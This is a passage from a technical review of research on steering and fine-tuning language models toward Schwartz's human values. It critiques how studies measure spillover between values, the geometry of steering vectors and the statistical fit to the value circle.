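According to Chen and Shen, their measure recovers Schwartz's circle without using it as an input. Their evidence is a plot of the ten VAT(*u*) scores in the theoretical order, where high scores tend to be next to each other. Conformity, tradition and security often had the highest coupling regardless of the target value, and these three are neighbors on the circle. But three values picked at random from the ten would also be neighbors one time in twelve.

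A more basic problem is that VAT(*u*), a single number for each value, measures how strongly that value is coupled to others but not which ones, so the ten numbers can't show how the values are ordered. The coupling matrix could show this order if adjacent values had positive correlations and opposing values negative ones, but Chen and Shen don't test it against the circle. They show the matrices as heatmaps and note that strong couplings often link distant values. This would fit the theory if those couplings were mostly negative, but Chen and Shen don't say whether they were.

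The same three values could stand out for a reason unrelated to steering. Each shift is the score after steering minus the model's original score, so all the interventions on one model share the same original scores. If the original scores for conformity and tradition rose and fell together across the scenes, their shifts would tend to as well, whichever value was the target.

In one of Chen and Shen's examples, suppressing power appears to have lowered benevolence too, although the circle predicts that benevolence should rise. At a free health fair, the model at first guides families to the services they need and offers to watch their children. After a prompt that suppresses power, it waits quietly and leaves the families to manage on their own. Chen and Shen chose the example because the change was large, so it isn't typical, but it shows how a model can treat giving up control over people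 as if it meant no longer helping them.

### Training on everyday values

Arora and colleagues studied what fine-tuned models write, not how they rate actions. They chose 15 values that people might want or fear in an assistant, including empathy, creativity, honesty, justice, legality and deception. For each value, they used DPO to train eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo families. Three started as base models, trained only to predict text, and five had already been post-trained to act as assistants. The trained models then answered 6,360 prompts about political issues, and a language model listed the values in each answer.

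The table shows the percentage of answers in which the target value appeared, averaged over the 15 values. Each range covers the models of one type.

| Models | No intervention | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.4–1.9 | 1.2–1.9 | 5.4–10.5 | 18.7–27.4 |
| Post-trained | 2.7–3.0 | 16.2–53.8 | 3.9–4.5 | 21.5–56.4 |

In post-trained models, training alone raised the target value by less than two percentage points, while a prompt raised it by 13 to 51 points. Arora and colleagues' results on other values come from models that received both, so in the assistants people use, most of the spillover they describe is probably an effect of the prompt. Base models give better evidence about fine-tuning because a prompt alone had no effect on them, though in them too, training and prompting together had a much stronger effect than training alone.

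Some related values rose together. Models trained and prompted for creativity often expressed innovation, and those trained for justice often expressed fairness and equality. Arora and colleagues list the five most common values for each target and show the frequencies of the others only in heatmaps. In the post-trained models, innovation was among the top five for creativity and curiosity but for no other target, so the effect seems specific to those two.

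Respect appeared in 12 of the 15 lists and understanding in 11, including those for violence and deception. Assistants express these values whatever the target, so they shouldn't count as spillover from any one value. The lists for deception and violence didn't include the target itself. A model that was supposed to become deceptive but expressed transparency instead is better described as resisting the change than as linking the two values.

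Training on each of the 15 target values also made the models more empathetic and more likely to validate the user's feelings and opinions. Humor and privacy had a similar effect to justice, so researchers who trained only on justice might have wrongly attributed the added warmth to that value in particular.

These results provide little evidence about Schwartz's circle, because most of the specific links are within a single value. In Schwartz's terms, creativity, curiosity and innovation all belong to self-direction, and justice, fairness and equality belong to universalism. A list of the most common values also can't show whether any opposing value fell.

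### Training on each of Schwartz's values in turn

A complete test would train one model per value and measure every value in each model, but nobody seems to have published such a transfer matrix for fine-tuning. The closest work is by Poole and Jahanbakhsh, who trained 19 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, one for each value in Schwartz's revised theory, and had GPT-4o-mini rate how strongly each answer expressed the values. They wanted to tailor advice to individual users, so for every question they combined the adapters for the two relevant values the user cared about most.

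The adapters made the advice fit users better. The average rank correlation between a user's priorities and the values in the model's answers rose from 0.13 to 0.38, and to 0.52 when a prompt also named the values. But the results don't show the effect of any single adapter, and the better fit could come from a rise in the two target values, from changes in the other values, or from both. Poole and Jahanbakhsh write that each target also moves an answer toward neighboring values and away from opposing ones, but they take this from the theory and don't measure it.

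They asked 51 people to rate both target values and other values in answers steered by a prompt, without adapters. Ratings rose by 0.19 points on a six-point scale for the target values and by 0.01 for other relevant values, but did not rise for irrelevant ones. These averages don't rule out spillover because they combine neighboring and opposing values, whose changes would cancel out if the circular model of values were right.

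Most of the materials for a full test already exist. Researchers could run each of the 19 adapters alone on the same questions and have the judge rate all 19 values. They would also need a control adapter trained on unrelated advice, and new preference pairs that set values against others from the same group. If these pairs sometimes preferred power over achievement, and each rejected value appeared equally often, the pairs would no longer have the circle's groups built into them. If achievement still rose with power, it would do so despite some direct training against it.

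Training can also penalize spillover. To build VISA, Chen and colleagues left the main model unchanged and trained a second one to rewrite its answers. The rewriter receives a target score for each of the ten values, including those that should stay the same. Its reward increases as its text gets closer to the whole profile, so an unwanted fall in benevolence lowers the reward just as a missed rise in power does. Training raised the cosine similarity between the target and measured profiles only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.71.

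## Whether value directions inside a model form a circle

Activation steering pushes a model along a value direction, so researchers can look for the circle before they steer anything, by measuring the angles between the directions. If *v*P and *v*B are the directions for power and benevolence, each of length 1, then adding *αv*P to a model's activations also moves them along *v*B by

*α* × cos(angle between *v*P and *v*B)

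If the angle between the power and benevolence directions is wider than 90 degrees, moving the model's activations toward power also moves them away from benevolence. Only steering the model can show whether its answers change accordingly.

### From contrasting answers to a direction

Abootorabi and colleagues built a dataset of 26,428 items, each with a question, an answer that expresses one of 20 values, and an answer intended to be neutral on that value. All but 911 items come from a public collection of arguments that people had labeled with values. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its premise as the value-expressing answer. A language model wrote the neutral answer, for example by objecting to a proposal's cost or pointing out its side effects.

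The simplest way to get a direction from such pairs is contrastive activation addition (CAA). The researcher runs the model on each question with each answer, records the activations at one layer, and calculates

*v* = average of (activations for the value-expressing answer − activations for the neutral answer)

Averaging cancels differences that vary randomly from pair to pair but keeps consistent ones, including unwanted ones. In most of these items, a person wrote the value-expressing answer, which supports a proposal, and a model wrote the neutral answer, which objects to it. All 20 directions therefore probably point partly toward human writing and agreement. Subtracting the average of the 20 directions from each one removes this shared component.

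Centering can't remove a flaw that affects only one value. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. They asked GPT-4o for texts that do and don't express the value of security. Of the 25 most frequent words in the first set, 22 were missing from the top 25 in the second, including "online", "digital" and "financial". A direction computed from these texts would have pointed partly toward computer security. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each text to reverse the value but keep the situation and sentence structure, which reduced the number of missing words from 22 to eight.

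Reversing the value creates a different problem. If the contrasting texts for security express stimulation, and those for stimulation express security, the two directions are

*v*(security) = security − stimulation

*v*(stimulation) = stimulation − security

These are exact opposites, however the model represents the two values. Neutral answers avoid this.

Jin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations to distinguish the two kinds of text, and used the direction perpendicular to its boundary instead of averaging differences. Han and colleagues tried a similar classifier in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. It recognized values very well (an F1 score of about 0.95), but its directions steered the model less effectively than averaged differences did, so a direction that detects a value well isn't necessarily the best one for changing it.

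### Directions from activations and directions from outputs

Abootorabi and colleagues compared seven steering methods. Four of them rely on how activations differ between the two kinds of answer:

- CAA adds the average difference.
- SAS (sparse activation steering) uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to translate activations into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. It averages the differences between features, drops the features common to both kinds of answer, and translates the result back.
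- SphericalSteer rotates the activations toward the CAA direction without changing their length.
- ODESteer fits a classifier and moves the activations in small steps toward the value-expressing side.

The other three start from the output the researcher wants:

- OPT adjusts a vector until adding it makes the value-expressing answer likely and the neutral answer unlikely.
- BiPO adjusts a vector with the same kind of objective as DPO, so that adding it favors one answer and subtracting it favors the other.
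- COLD-Steer estimates how one small training step on the value-expressing answers would change the activations, and applies that change directly.

Some of these methods have no single vector to compare, so the researchers used the average shift that each method causes in the activations. They centered the 20 shifts, calculated the cosine for each of the 190 pairs, and correlated these cosines with those of an ideal circle. The table gives the rank correlations.

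| Method | Qwen3.5-9B base | Qwen3.5-9B instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Raw activations (no steering) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

The methods based on activation differences fit the circle better than the optimized methods in all three models. SphericalSteer adds little independent evidence because it uses CAA's direction.

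Even the best fit is loose. The linear correlation for SAS is also 0.51, so the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the cosines (0.51² = 0.26). The average cosine was 0.40 higher for closely related values than for values in opposing groups. A perfect circle would give a difference of about 1.6. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so the directions need not lie in a plane, and most of each direction probably lies outside it.

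People's values also form an imperfect circle. *Value Faces* (2026) finds that correlations between the values people show in conversation fall with distance around the circle, from 0.26 for adjacent values to −0.17 for opposing ones. The correlation between distance and similarity was −0.54, about as strong as the best result for a model. This comparison is rough because *Value Faces* correlates ratings of conversations, while the model study compares vectors.

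The circular pattern is unlikely to be a fluke of the sample. With a new set of items, the correlation on Qwen's base model was 0.45 for SAS and 0.44 for CAA, and with paraphrased items it was 0.44 and 0.46. But the published *p*-values make the result look more certain than it is, because the 190 pairs aren't independent. Small differences between methods mean little, because paraphrasing alone raised ODESteer's correlation from 0.27 to 0.43.

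The figure for raw activations may be too low because the researchers apparently did not center the vectors by subtracting their mean. The activations come from the value-expressing answers alone, and their average cosine was only 0.001 higher for closely related values than for opposing ones. A gap that small suggests that all 20 vectors were nearly parallel, which is impossible for centered vectors. Centering might reveal more of a circle in the unsteered model, which would mean the steering methods contribute less to it than the results suggest.

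### Why optimized directions may not form a circle

Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that the optimized methods find shortcuts, meaning directions that produce the right answer without representing the value. On Qwen's base model, OPT and BiPO raised the target values almost as much as SAS did, so their vectors do work. But many vectors may give the desired output, and optimization can produce any of them.

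Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why. For a small push, the change in the model's output is approximately

change in output ≈ *αJv*

where *J* is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each activation. Some vectors *w* have no effect on the output, because *Jw* = 0. Adding any of them to *v* gives a new vector that points elsewhere but does the same thing.

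They tested this on two models and five traits, such as politeness and truthfulness. Adding a random vector at a right angle to the steering vector changed the measured trait by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. They also extracted each trait's vector in two ways. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects were similar. The most extreme case is weaker evidence than it seems, because two vectors that point in partly opposite directions but have similar effects may both have had little effect.

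If every optimized vector includes a large arbitrary part, the cosines between the vectors will be mostly noise, even if the parts that steer the model form a circle. The near-zero correlations for OPT and BiPO are therefore weak evidence against a circular arrangement of values in the model. Researchers could test for a circle by optimizing each vector many times from different random starting points and averaging the results, since the arbitrary parts should mostly cancel.

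### Model size and instruction tuning

Larger models fit the circle better. With CAA, the rank correlations within each family were:

- Qwen3.5: 0.25 with 0.8 billion parameters, 0.34 with 2 billion, 0.41 with 4 billion and 0.46 with 9 billion
- Gemma 3: 0.13 with 1 billion, 0.30 with 4 billion and 0.41 with 12 billion
- Qwen2.5: 0.24 with 7 billion, 0.31 with 14 billion and 0.33 with 32 billion

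SphericalSteer shows the same trend in the two Qwen families, but again uses CAA's direction. The correlation in raw activations changed much less, and not steadily. Nobody has published the same measurement for today's largest models, so it is unclear whether the fit keeps improving.

Comparisons between families are less reliable. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that newer families organize values more faithfully, partly because Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.46 and the older Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.37. But in their comparison of steering methods, the same Llama model scored 0.50 with CAA, which is higher than Qwen3.5-9B's score. Gemma 4, a recent and capable model with 31 billion parameters, scored 0.38, lower than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

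Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, weakened the circle in Qwen3.5-9B. CAA's correlation dropped from 0.46 to 0.24 and SAS's from 0.51 to 0.33. With SAS, the gap between closely related and opposing values hardly changed (0.40 before and 0.39 after), so tuning must have disturbed mainly the pairs in between. This comparison covers only one model. If the result holds for others, tests on base models will overstate how circular the values of ordinary assistants are.

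### Similarity that comes from the labels

Arguments labeled with several values can make value directions look alike, and the dataset has many such arguments. The 25,517 items from the argument collection are based on at most 9,324 arguments, so each argument supplies items for nearly three values on average.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *a* and *b* be the true directions for two values, equally long and completely unrelated. Suppose a share *q* of the examples for each value also expresses the other. The extracted directions are then *a* + *qb* and *b* + *qa*, and the cosine between them is

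2*q* / (1 + *q*²)

With *q* = 0.3, two unrelated values have a cosine of 0.55. Centering then pushes the cosine below zero for pairs that rarely occur together. If annotators often label the same argument with neighboring values and rarely with opposing ones, the labels alone could produce a circle.

To check for this, Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with their second set of items, about half of which had a single label. On Qwen's base model, the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA and from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS. On Llama, the correlation for CAA fell less, from 0.50 to 0.43. Since the other half of the items still had several labels, overlapping labels could explain part of the remaining correlation too.

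The researchers note that the correlation for raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12 on Qwen, and attribute some of the decline to the different mix of arguments. That may be right, but it doesn't rule out an effect from overlapping labels. Raw activations come from the same arguments, so overlapping labels would inflate their correlation too, and reducing the overlap would lower both correlations.

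*Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), which is about detecting values in text, uses a comparison that would help here. It ignores the theory and calculates the distance between two values from their labels:

distance = 1 − (texts with both labels / texts with at least one of them)

If this distance predicted the cosines between value directions as well as Schwartz's circle does, the labels would be a sufficient explanation.

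People who argue for equality often appeal to kindness as well, and a model trained on human writing may well learn the two together, so the overlap isn't simply an error. But testing whether raising one value affects another requires a direction for that value alone.

### Directions from ordinary and prompted answers

Han and colleagues extracted two directions for each of Schwartz's ten values, one from a model's ordinary answers and one from its prompted answers, using 26,334 queries from real chatbot users. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers subtracted the average activations of one set from those of the other.

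They then split each pair of directions into a shared axis, which captures what the two have in common, and a difference axis at a right angle to it, which captures how they differ. In Qwen2.5-7B, the shared axes of the ten values formed clusters that matched Schwartz's higher-order groups. Two dimensions explained 72.5% of the variance among these axes, compared with about 22% for ten unrelated directions. The difference axes showed no such arrangement, which makes sense if a prompt mostly adds a general tendency to follow instructions.

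When Han and colleagues compared the shared axes with the theoretical circle, the fit was much weaker than it looks on the map. The table gives *R*² from Procrustes analysis for the ten values.

| Model | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled value names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |

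The shared axes scored clearly higher than shuffled names in all three models, but higher than random directions only in Qwen2.5-7B. Neither baseline contains information about values, so they should score about the same. It is unclear why random directions did better. The four higher-order groups fitted better, with *R*² between 0.60 and 0.71, but four groups in random order average about 0.5. All three models were instruction-tuned, so the weak fit is consistent with the drop that Abootorabi and colleagues observed after tuning.

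The signs of the axes are another possible problem. Singular value decomposition produces each axis as a line without determining which end is positive. Han and colleagues give a rule for choosing the sign of the difference axis but not of the shared axis. If some of the shared axes pointed the wrong way, similar values would land on opposite sides of the map. Flipped axes could also raise the variance that two dimensions explain. Making each shared axis point the same way as the two directions it came from would fix this.

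Comparing these vectors with directions from other research gives some evidence that they capture the intended values. When the directions came from ordinary answers, benevolence had a cosine of 0.31 with a direction for altruism, and power had a cosine of 0.03. When they came from prompted answers, the cosines were 0.42 for benevolence and 0.23 for power. Power shouldn't resemble altruism, so the 0.23 probably reflects something the prompted directions share, such as playing a role. Without centering, that shared part would make conflicting values look compatible.

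### Causal graphs of values

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined which values influence which others, and concluded that this structure differs markedly between language models and humans. They tested two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, on 17 values, such as empathy, resilience and social cynicism, drawn from a collection of psychological questionnaires. Only achievement shares its name with one of Schwartz's ten values.

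The researchers gave each model 100 invented roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type, plus one empty role. They combined every role with 25 ways of amplifying a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, which produced 2,525 value profiles per model. An algorithm then searched the profiles for causal links between values. It dropped the link between any two values that were unrelated once other values were held constant, then worked out the direction of the remaining links where it could.

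For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o draw a graph of the same values based on Schwartz's theory and common sense. They tested both graphs with 25 new roles and new questions. If a graph was accurate, then when one value changed, the values downstream of it should have changed more often than the rest. The table shows how often the downstream values changed.

| Model and intervention | Model's own graph: downstream / other | GPT-4o's graph: downstream / other |
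|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, roles | 0.69 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.60 |
| Gemma 2B, features | 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.43 / 0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, roles | 0.57 / 0.47 | 0.45 / 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, features | 0.74 / 0.46 | 0.49 / 0.55 |

The models' own graphs predicted the changes in every case. The values that GPT-4o's graph placed downstream changed less often than the others, the opposite of what the graph predicted. But that graph is one model's guess about how the values are related, and no human data went into it, so its failure doesn't show that values are linked differently in people.

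The links in the models' own graphs may not be causal either. The algorithm assumes that nothing outside the graph affects two values at once, but a role can easily do so. Changing the role shifted 14.6 of Gemma's 17 values on average, and 7.7 of Llama's. Amplifying a single feature shifted only about four in either model, so the feature results are less vulnerable to this problem.

This test also can't confirm or refute the circle, because it treats increases and decreases in a value alike. If raising achievement lowered empathy in one model and raised it in another, the test would count both results as successes for a graph that links the two values. A fairer comparison with people would apply the same algorithm to human answers to the same questionnaires and record the direction of each change.

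## What adding one value direction does to the other values

Suppose the directions for power and universalism both have length 1 and an inner product of 0.7, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. Adding *α* times the power direction to a model's activations then also moves them by 0.7*α* along the universalism direction. A researcher who only wanted to raise power has applied 70% of the push they would use to raise universalism. This leakage is a matter of geometry, so it happens whatever the model does next. But it describes the activations, not the answers. If a researcher adds a small multiple *α* of *v*A, the direction for value *A*, the change in the model's score on value *B* is roughly

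*α* × (*v*A · *r*B)

where *r*B describes how the score responds to each activation. The inner product of two value directions therefore predicts spillover only if *r*B points roughly the same way as the direction for *B*. Leakage and spillover also differ in symmetry. The inner product of power and universalism is the same in either order, but steering toward power can affect universalism more than steering toward universalism affects power.

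### How a shared component can raise every value

Value directions overlap partly because they all contain the same shared component. Each one can be written as

*v* = shared component + value-specific part

with the two parts at a right angle. Suppose the shared component makes up 0.75 of the squared length of each direction and the value-specific part makes up 0.25. If the value-specific parts form a perfect circle, the cosine between two directions is

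0.75 + 0.25 × cos(*d*)

where *d* is the angle between the two values on the circle. The table gives the results for 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart.

| Steps from the target | Cosine of the full directions | Cosine of the value-specific parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (adjacent) | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.60 | −0.59 |
| 10 (opposite) | 0.50 | −1 |

In this example, steering toward any value also pushes the model toward the opposite value, half as hard as toward the target. If the scores respond to these pushes, all 20 values rise. The average push on the values other than the target is 0.74. The adjacent value gets 0.25 more than that and the opposite value gets 0.24 less, so the circular pattern appears only relative to this average. A researcher who centers the scores would therefore report that the opposite value fell, even though users would see the model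 express it more.

Steering toward several values at once makes the shared component more dominant. Adding the directions for two opposite values doubles the shared component and cancels the value-specific parts, so the model is pushed strongly toward values in general but not toward either target. This may help explain a problem Poole and Jahanbakhsh had when steering Llama 3.1 8B toward users' priorities. With more than two value vectors, each one's effect tended to weaken and the text was more likely to become incoherent, so they used no more than two.

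Subtracting the average direction before steering removes the shared component but not spillover. In the example, the cosine with the opposite value changes from +0.50 to −1. Steering would then lower the opposite value, as expected from the circle, even if the developer wants it to stay unchanged.

### Transfer among 20 values

Abootorabi and colleagues measured how steering toward each of 20 values changed a model's choice of answers on all 20. They tested two base models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the seven steering methods whose directions they had compared. This produced 14 transfer matrices, each 20 by 20.

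The table compares the four methods that use activation differences with the three that optimize a vector for its effect on the output. The gain is the average rise in the target value, in percentage points. The decline score is BMD-ρ, which is 1 if the average effect falls at every step around the circle.

| Methods | Gain, Qwen | Decline score, Qwen | Gain, Llama | Decline score, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
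| Activation differences | 9.4 to 11.7 | 0.33 to 0.83 | 6.6 to 19.9 | 0.43 to 0.99 |
| Optimized | 5.5 to 9.6 | 0.08 to 0.20 | 6.0 to 7.5 | below 0 |

The best results fit the circle very closely. A score of 0.99 means the averages at ten distances were in the predicted order except for one swap of neighbors. The lower scores are much less informative. If all orders of the ten averages were equally likely, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.33, so ODESteer's 0.33 on Qwen is only one standard deviation above chance. Its lead over the best optimized method (0.33 against 0.20) could easily be noise, although Abootorabi and colleagues call it a clear margin.

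They also read the negative scores on Llama as a sign that the optimized vectors systematically help opposing values more than adjacent ones. That would be strange, since the vectors themselves showed almost no relation to the circle. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a negative score only if the score is below about −0.65.

The two kinds of method can be compared most fairly on Qwen, where most of them raised the target by similar amounts. On Llama, three of the methods based on activation differences raised the target by 18 to 20 points, about three times as much as the optimized methods, and larger effects are easier to distinguish from noise. ODESteer, the exception, raised the target by only 6.6 points on Llama, about as much as the optimized methods, but still scored at least 0.43.

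These results are better evidence about the optimized vectors than the angles between them are. The arbitrary part of an optimized vector could hide a circle in the angles, but not in the transfer matrix, which records only effects on the output. If the part of each vector that steers the model followed the circle, the decline scores should have shown it, at least on Qwen. The low scores suggest that these vectors raise the target value in some other way.

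Steering may raise accuracy on the target value through a general preference for human writing, which would favor most of the value-expressing answers over the neutral ones. Accuracy on the other 19 values would then rise too. Two-way centering would remove nearly all of that effect and leave noise, which would look like the scores for the optimized methods. The raw matrices would show whether this happened, but the published transfer scores all come from centered matrices.

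The published results show that opposing values did worse than adjacent ones, but they can't support the abstract's claim that steering "suppresses opposing ones". Centering makes the residuals in each row average zero, so some have to be negative even if every value rose. The researchers also centered the value directions before measuring the angles between them, but their formula for CAA adds the uncentered direction to the model, so any shared component was present during steering.

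### Whether the angles predict the transfer

Across the 14 combinations of method and model, TWTM, the distance-weighted transfer score, had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the fit of the value directions to the circle and a correlation of 0.78 with the target's gain. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the fit to the circle is the better predictor, but 14 points are too few to tell the two apart. Even if the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation would run from about 0.55 to 0.95. They aren't, because CAA and SphericalSteer use the same direction and every method appears twice.

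Most of the 0.84 correlation could come from the difference between the two kinds of method. All eight combinations that use activation differences fit the circle better than the six that use optimized vectors. If those eight also had higher transfer scores, but the order within each group were random, the correlation would still average 0.74. The result is therefore weak evidence that, among methods of the same kind, directions that fit the circle better produce spillover that follows the circle more closely.

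TWTM also grows with the size of the effects, which favors the target's gain as a predictor. On the hierarchical score, which depends only on the order of the effects, geometry's lead over the target's gain was 0.18 instead of 0.06. This fits the researchers' conclusion better, though it comes from the same 14 points.

The dataset's overlapping labels also affect both measures, so the angles and the transfer could agree even if the model didn't link the values.

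### Four values in climate debates

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) measured non-target values directly, without centering. Their four values are scientific accuracy, technology and economic efficiency, social justice, and long-term sustainability. The experiment tests whether overlap between directions causes spillover, but it can't test the circular prediction because these values don't form a circle.

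Each direction is the average difference in activations, across 1,255 questions about climate, between a prompt that assigned a persona, such as an environmental justice advocate, and a neutral prompt. A judge model compared steered and unsteered answers to the same question and picked the one that put more emphasis on a given value. Ties counted as half a win, so a 50% win rate means no change.

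The directions overlapped heavily. Pan and colleagues describe the inner products as 0.70 to 0.85, but their full tables show a wider range, from 0.54 to 0.87 in Llama 3.2 3B, with an average of 0.69. If the value-specific parts were unrelated, the shared component would make up about 69% of each direction's squared length, close to the three quarters in the example above. Pan and colleagues interpret the shared component as a general tendency to be opinionated. It could also be the effect of taking on any persona, since every direction comes from comparing a persona with no persona.

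To remove the overlap, Pan and colleagues add the target's direction and subtract enough of the others to cancel any movement along them. Suppose two directions of length 1 have an inner product of 0.7. Adding 1.96 times the first and subtracting 1.37 times the second moves the activations by 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1 along the first, and by 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0 along the second. The inverse of the matrix of inner products gives these amounts for any number of values. The correction needs no further training and keeps the activations from moving along the other directions, but it doesn't guarantee that the emphasis on the other values stays the same.

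The table gives the results for three models, with the share of comparisons in which the steered answer put more emphasis on the value.

| Model and directions | Inner products | Target | Non-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, persona | 0.54 to 0.87 | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| Same, corrected | | 56.8% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, classifier | −0.12 to 0.21 | 55.5% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, persona | 0.58 to 0.80 | 50.2% | 48.9% |
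| Same, corrected | | 52.9% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, persona | 0.22 to 0.76 | 59.6% | 57.1% |
| Same, corrected | | 65.0% | 57.8% |

In Pan and colleagues' main experiment, on Llama 3.2 3B, uncorrected steering raised the target value by 5.2 points and didn't raise the others. If the effects had been proportional to the inner products, the other values would have risen by about 3.6 points, to 53.6%. On the larger Llama model, uncorrected steering barely changed any value. On Qwen, the other values rose nearly as much as the target, so only those results fit the paper's conclusion that uncorrected methods "increase value emphasis uniformly rather than specifically".

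The third row of the table is the clearest evidence against the leakage explanation. Its directions come from classifiers that detect whether a question involves a value. These directions hardly overlap, while the persona directions overlap much more, yet the two sets had almost exactly the same effects on the target and the other values.

When Pan and colleagues used the personas as ordinary prompts, the effects also differed from what one would expect from the inner products. On average, a persona raised its own value by 2.2 points on a ten-point scale and lowered the others by 0.3. The directions for technology and sustainability have an inner product of 0.76 in one Llama model and 0.80 in the other, but the technology persona lowered sustainability by 0.50 and the sustainability persona lowered technology by 0.65. The effects weren't symmetric either. The social justice persona raised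 sustainability by 0.90, while the sustainability persona raised social justice by only 0.05. These are averages over just 20 questions, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a large inner product means two values will rise together.

### What the correction changes

Pan and colleagues score each method by subtracting the non-target figure from the target figure. On Llama 3.2 3B, the correction raised this score from 5.9 to 14.0 points, and about four fifths of the increase came from the other values falling. This meets their goal of keeping spillover at or below 50%. If spillover instead means any change in a non-target value, the correction increased it, moving the other values from 0.6 to 7.1 points below no change.

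One would expect this if uncorrected steering wasn't raising the other values. The correction subtracts their directions to cancel a rise, so when there is no rise, it pushes them down. On Qwen, uncorrected steering did raise the other values, and the correction failed to bring them back down. They stayed at about 57%, even though the activations no longer moved along their directions.

The target value improved much more in human ratings than in the judge model's ratings. Four people compared 240 pairs of steered and unsteered answers from the same experiment. For the target value, they picked the steered answer in 15% of the pairs without the correction and 33% with it. For the other values, they picked it in 12% without the correction and 14% with it. Pan and colleagues had expected the correction to lower the rate for the other values. Those values may still have fallen, because the raters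 often called a tie and these rates don't show how often they picked the unsteered answer.

The sample answers also leave open whether steering causes the spillover. One user asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation. Steered toward scientific accuracy without the correction, the model argued from cost savings and property values. With the correction, it suggested taking photographs and measuring the insulation. Pan and colleagues treat the cost argument as leakage from economic efficiency, but they don't show the unsteered answer, and a model might well bring up costs in response to this question without any steering.

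The size of the improvement also doesn't closely match the amount of overlap. In a second experiment, on medical ethics, the directions overlapped much less, but the correction improved the score by 11.7 points, compared with 8.1 for climate. With eight and ten climate values instead of four, uncorrected steering raised the other values slightly more than the target, while corrected steering raised the target more. Those experiments used only 50 questions each.

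This correction would be hard to apply to Schwartz's values because neighbors on the circle overlap so much. In the earlier example, where adjacent directions have a cosine of 0.988, separating just two of them means adding the first about 41 times over and subtracting the second almost as many times, so small errors in either direction become huge. With all 20 values the formula has no solution, because directions made up of a shared component and a position on a circle span only three dimensions. Real directions have other components that make a solution possible. But to move a model toward power without moving it toward achievement at all, a vector would have to rely on whatever power doesn't share with achievement, which may be a small part of what power means.

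### Stronger steering and steering away from a value

If leakage determined spillover, stronger steering would increase the target value and the other values in the same proportion. Pan and colleagues tested five steering strengths on Llama 3.2 3B, with 20 questions at each strength.

| Strength | Target | Non-target | Target, corrected | Non-target, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 71.2% | 64.6% |
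| 20 | 65.6% | 64.6% | 74.4% | 61.0% |
| 26 | 68.1% | 63.7% | 73.8% | 63.3% |
| 35 | 71.9% | 64.8% | 80.0% | 55.2% |
| 45 | 74.4% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 47.3% |

The paper says that uncorrected steering raises the target value and the other values roughly in proportion. But in its table, the target rises steadily as steering gets stronger while the other values stay at about 64%, so stronger steering was more specific to the target.

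The other values must have risen from 50% somewhere below the weakest setting and then stopped rising. At that setting, they were about as high with the correction as without it, although the corrected and uncorrected vectors point in quite different directions. One explanation is that adding almost any vector of this length changes the text in a way the judge scores as more emphasis on every value. Steering with a random vector of the same length would test this.

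The figures are also hard to reconcile with the main experiment, which used a strength of 26 on the same model. The other values were at 49.4% in that experiment, 14 points lower than in this test. An estimate from twenty questions is noisy, but 14 points is a large gap to attribute to noise.

Very strong steering damages the text, and then changes in other values mean little. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a model steered toward tradition with CAA began writing "holays" for "holidays". Milder damage is harder to spot. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh steered Llama 3.1 8B, a judge's rating of the advice's reasoning dropped from 4.0 to 3.5 out of 5. A judge may score a muddled answer lower on several values at once.

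Subtracting a direction reverses every push in the leakage calculation, including those from the shared component. In the example with 20 values, steering away from power would also push the model away from universalism, although the circle predicts that universalism should rise. A developer trying to reduce a model's expression of power could end up reducing its expression of every value.

Comparing the effects of adding and subtracting a direction helps to identify damage, because damage occurs in both cases. It can't separate the effect of the shared component from a value-specific effect, because both change sign. To separate them, researchers would have to subtract the average direction before steering, or steer with the shared component alone and see which values change. Neither Abootorabi and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues report what steering away from a value does to the others,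 so it is unknown whether spillover is symmetric.

### Methods that limit the push

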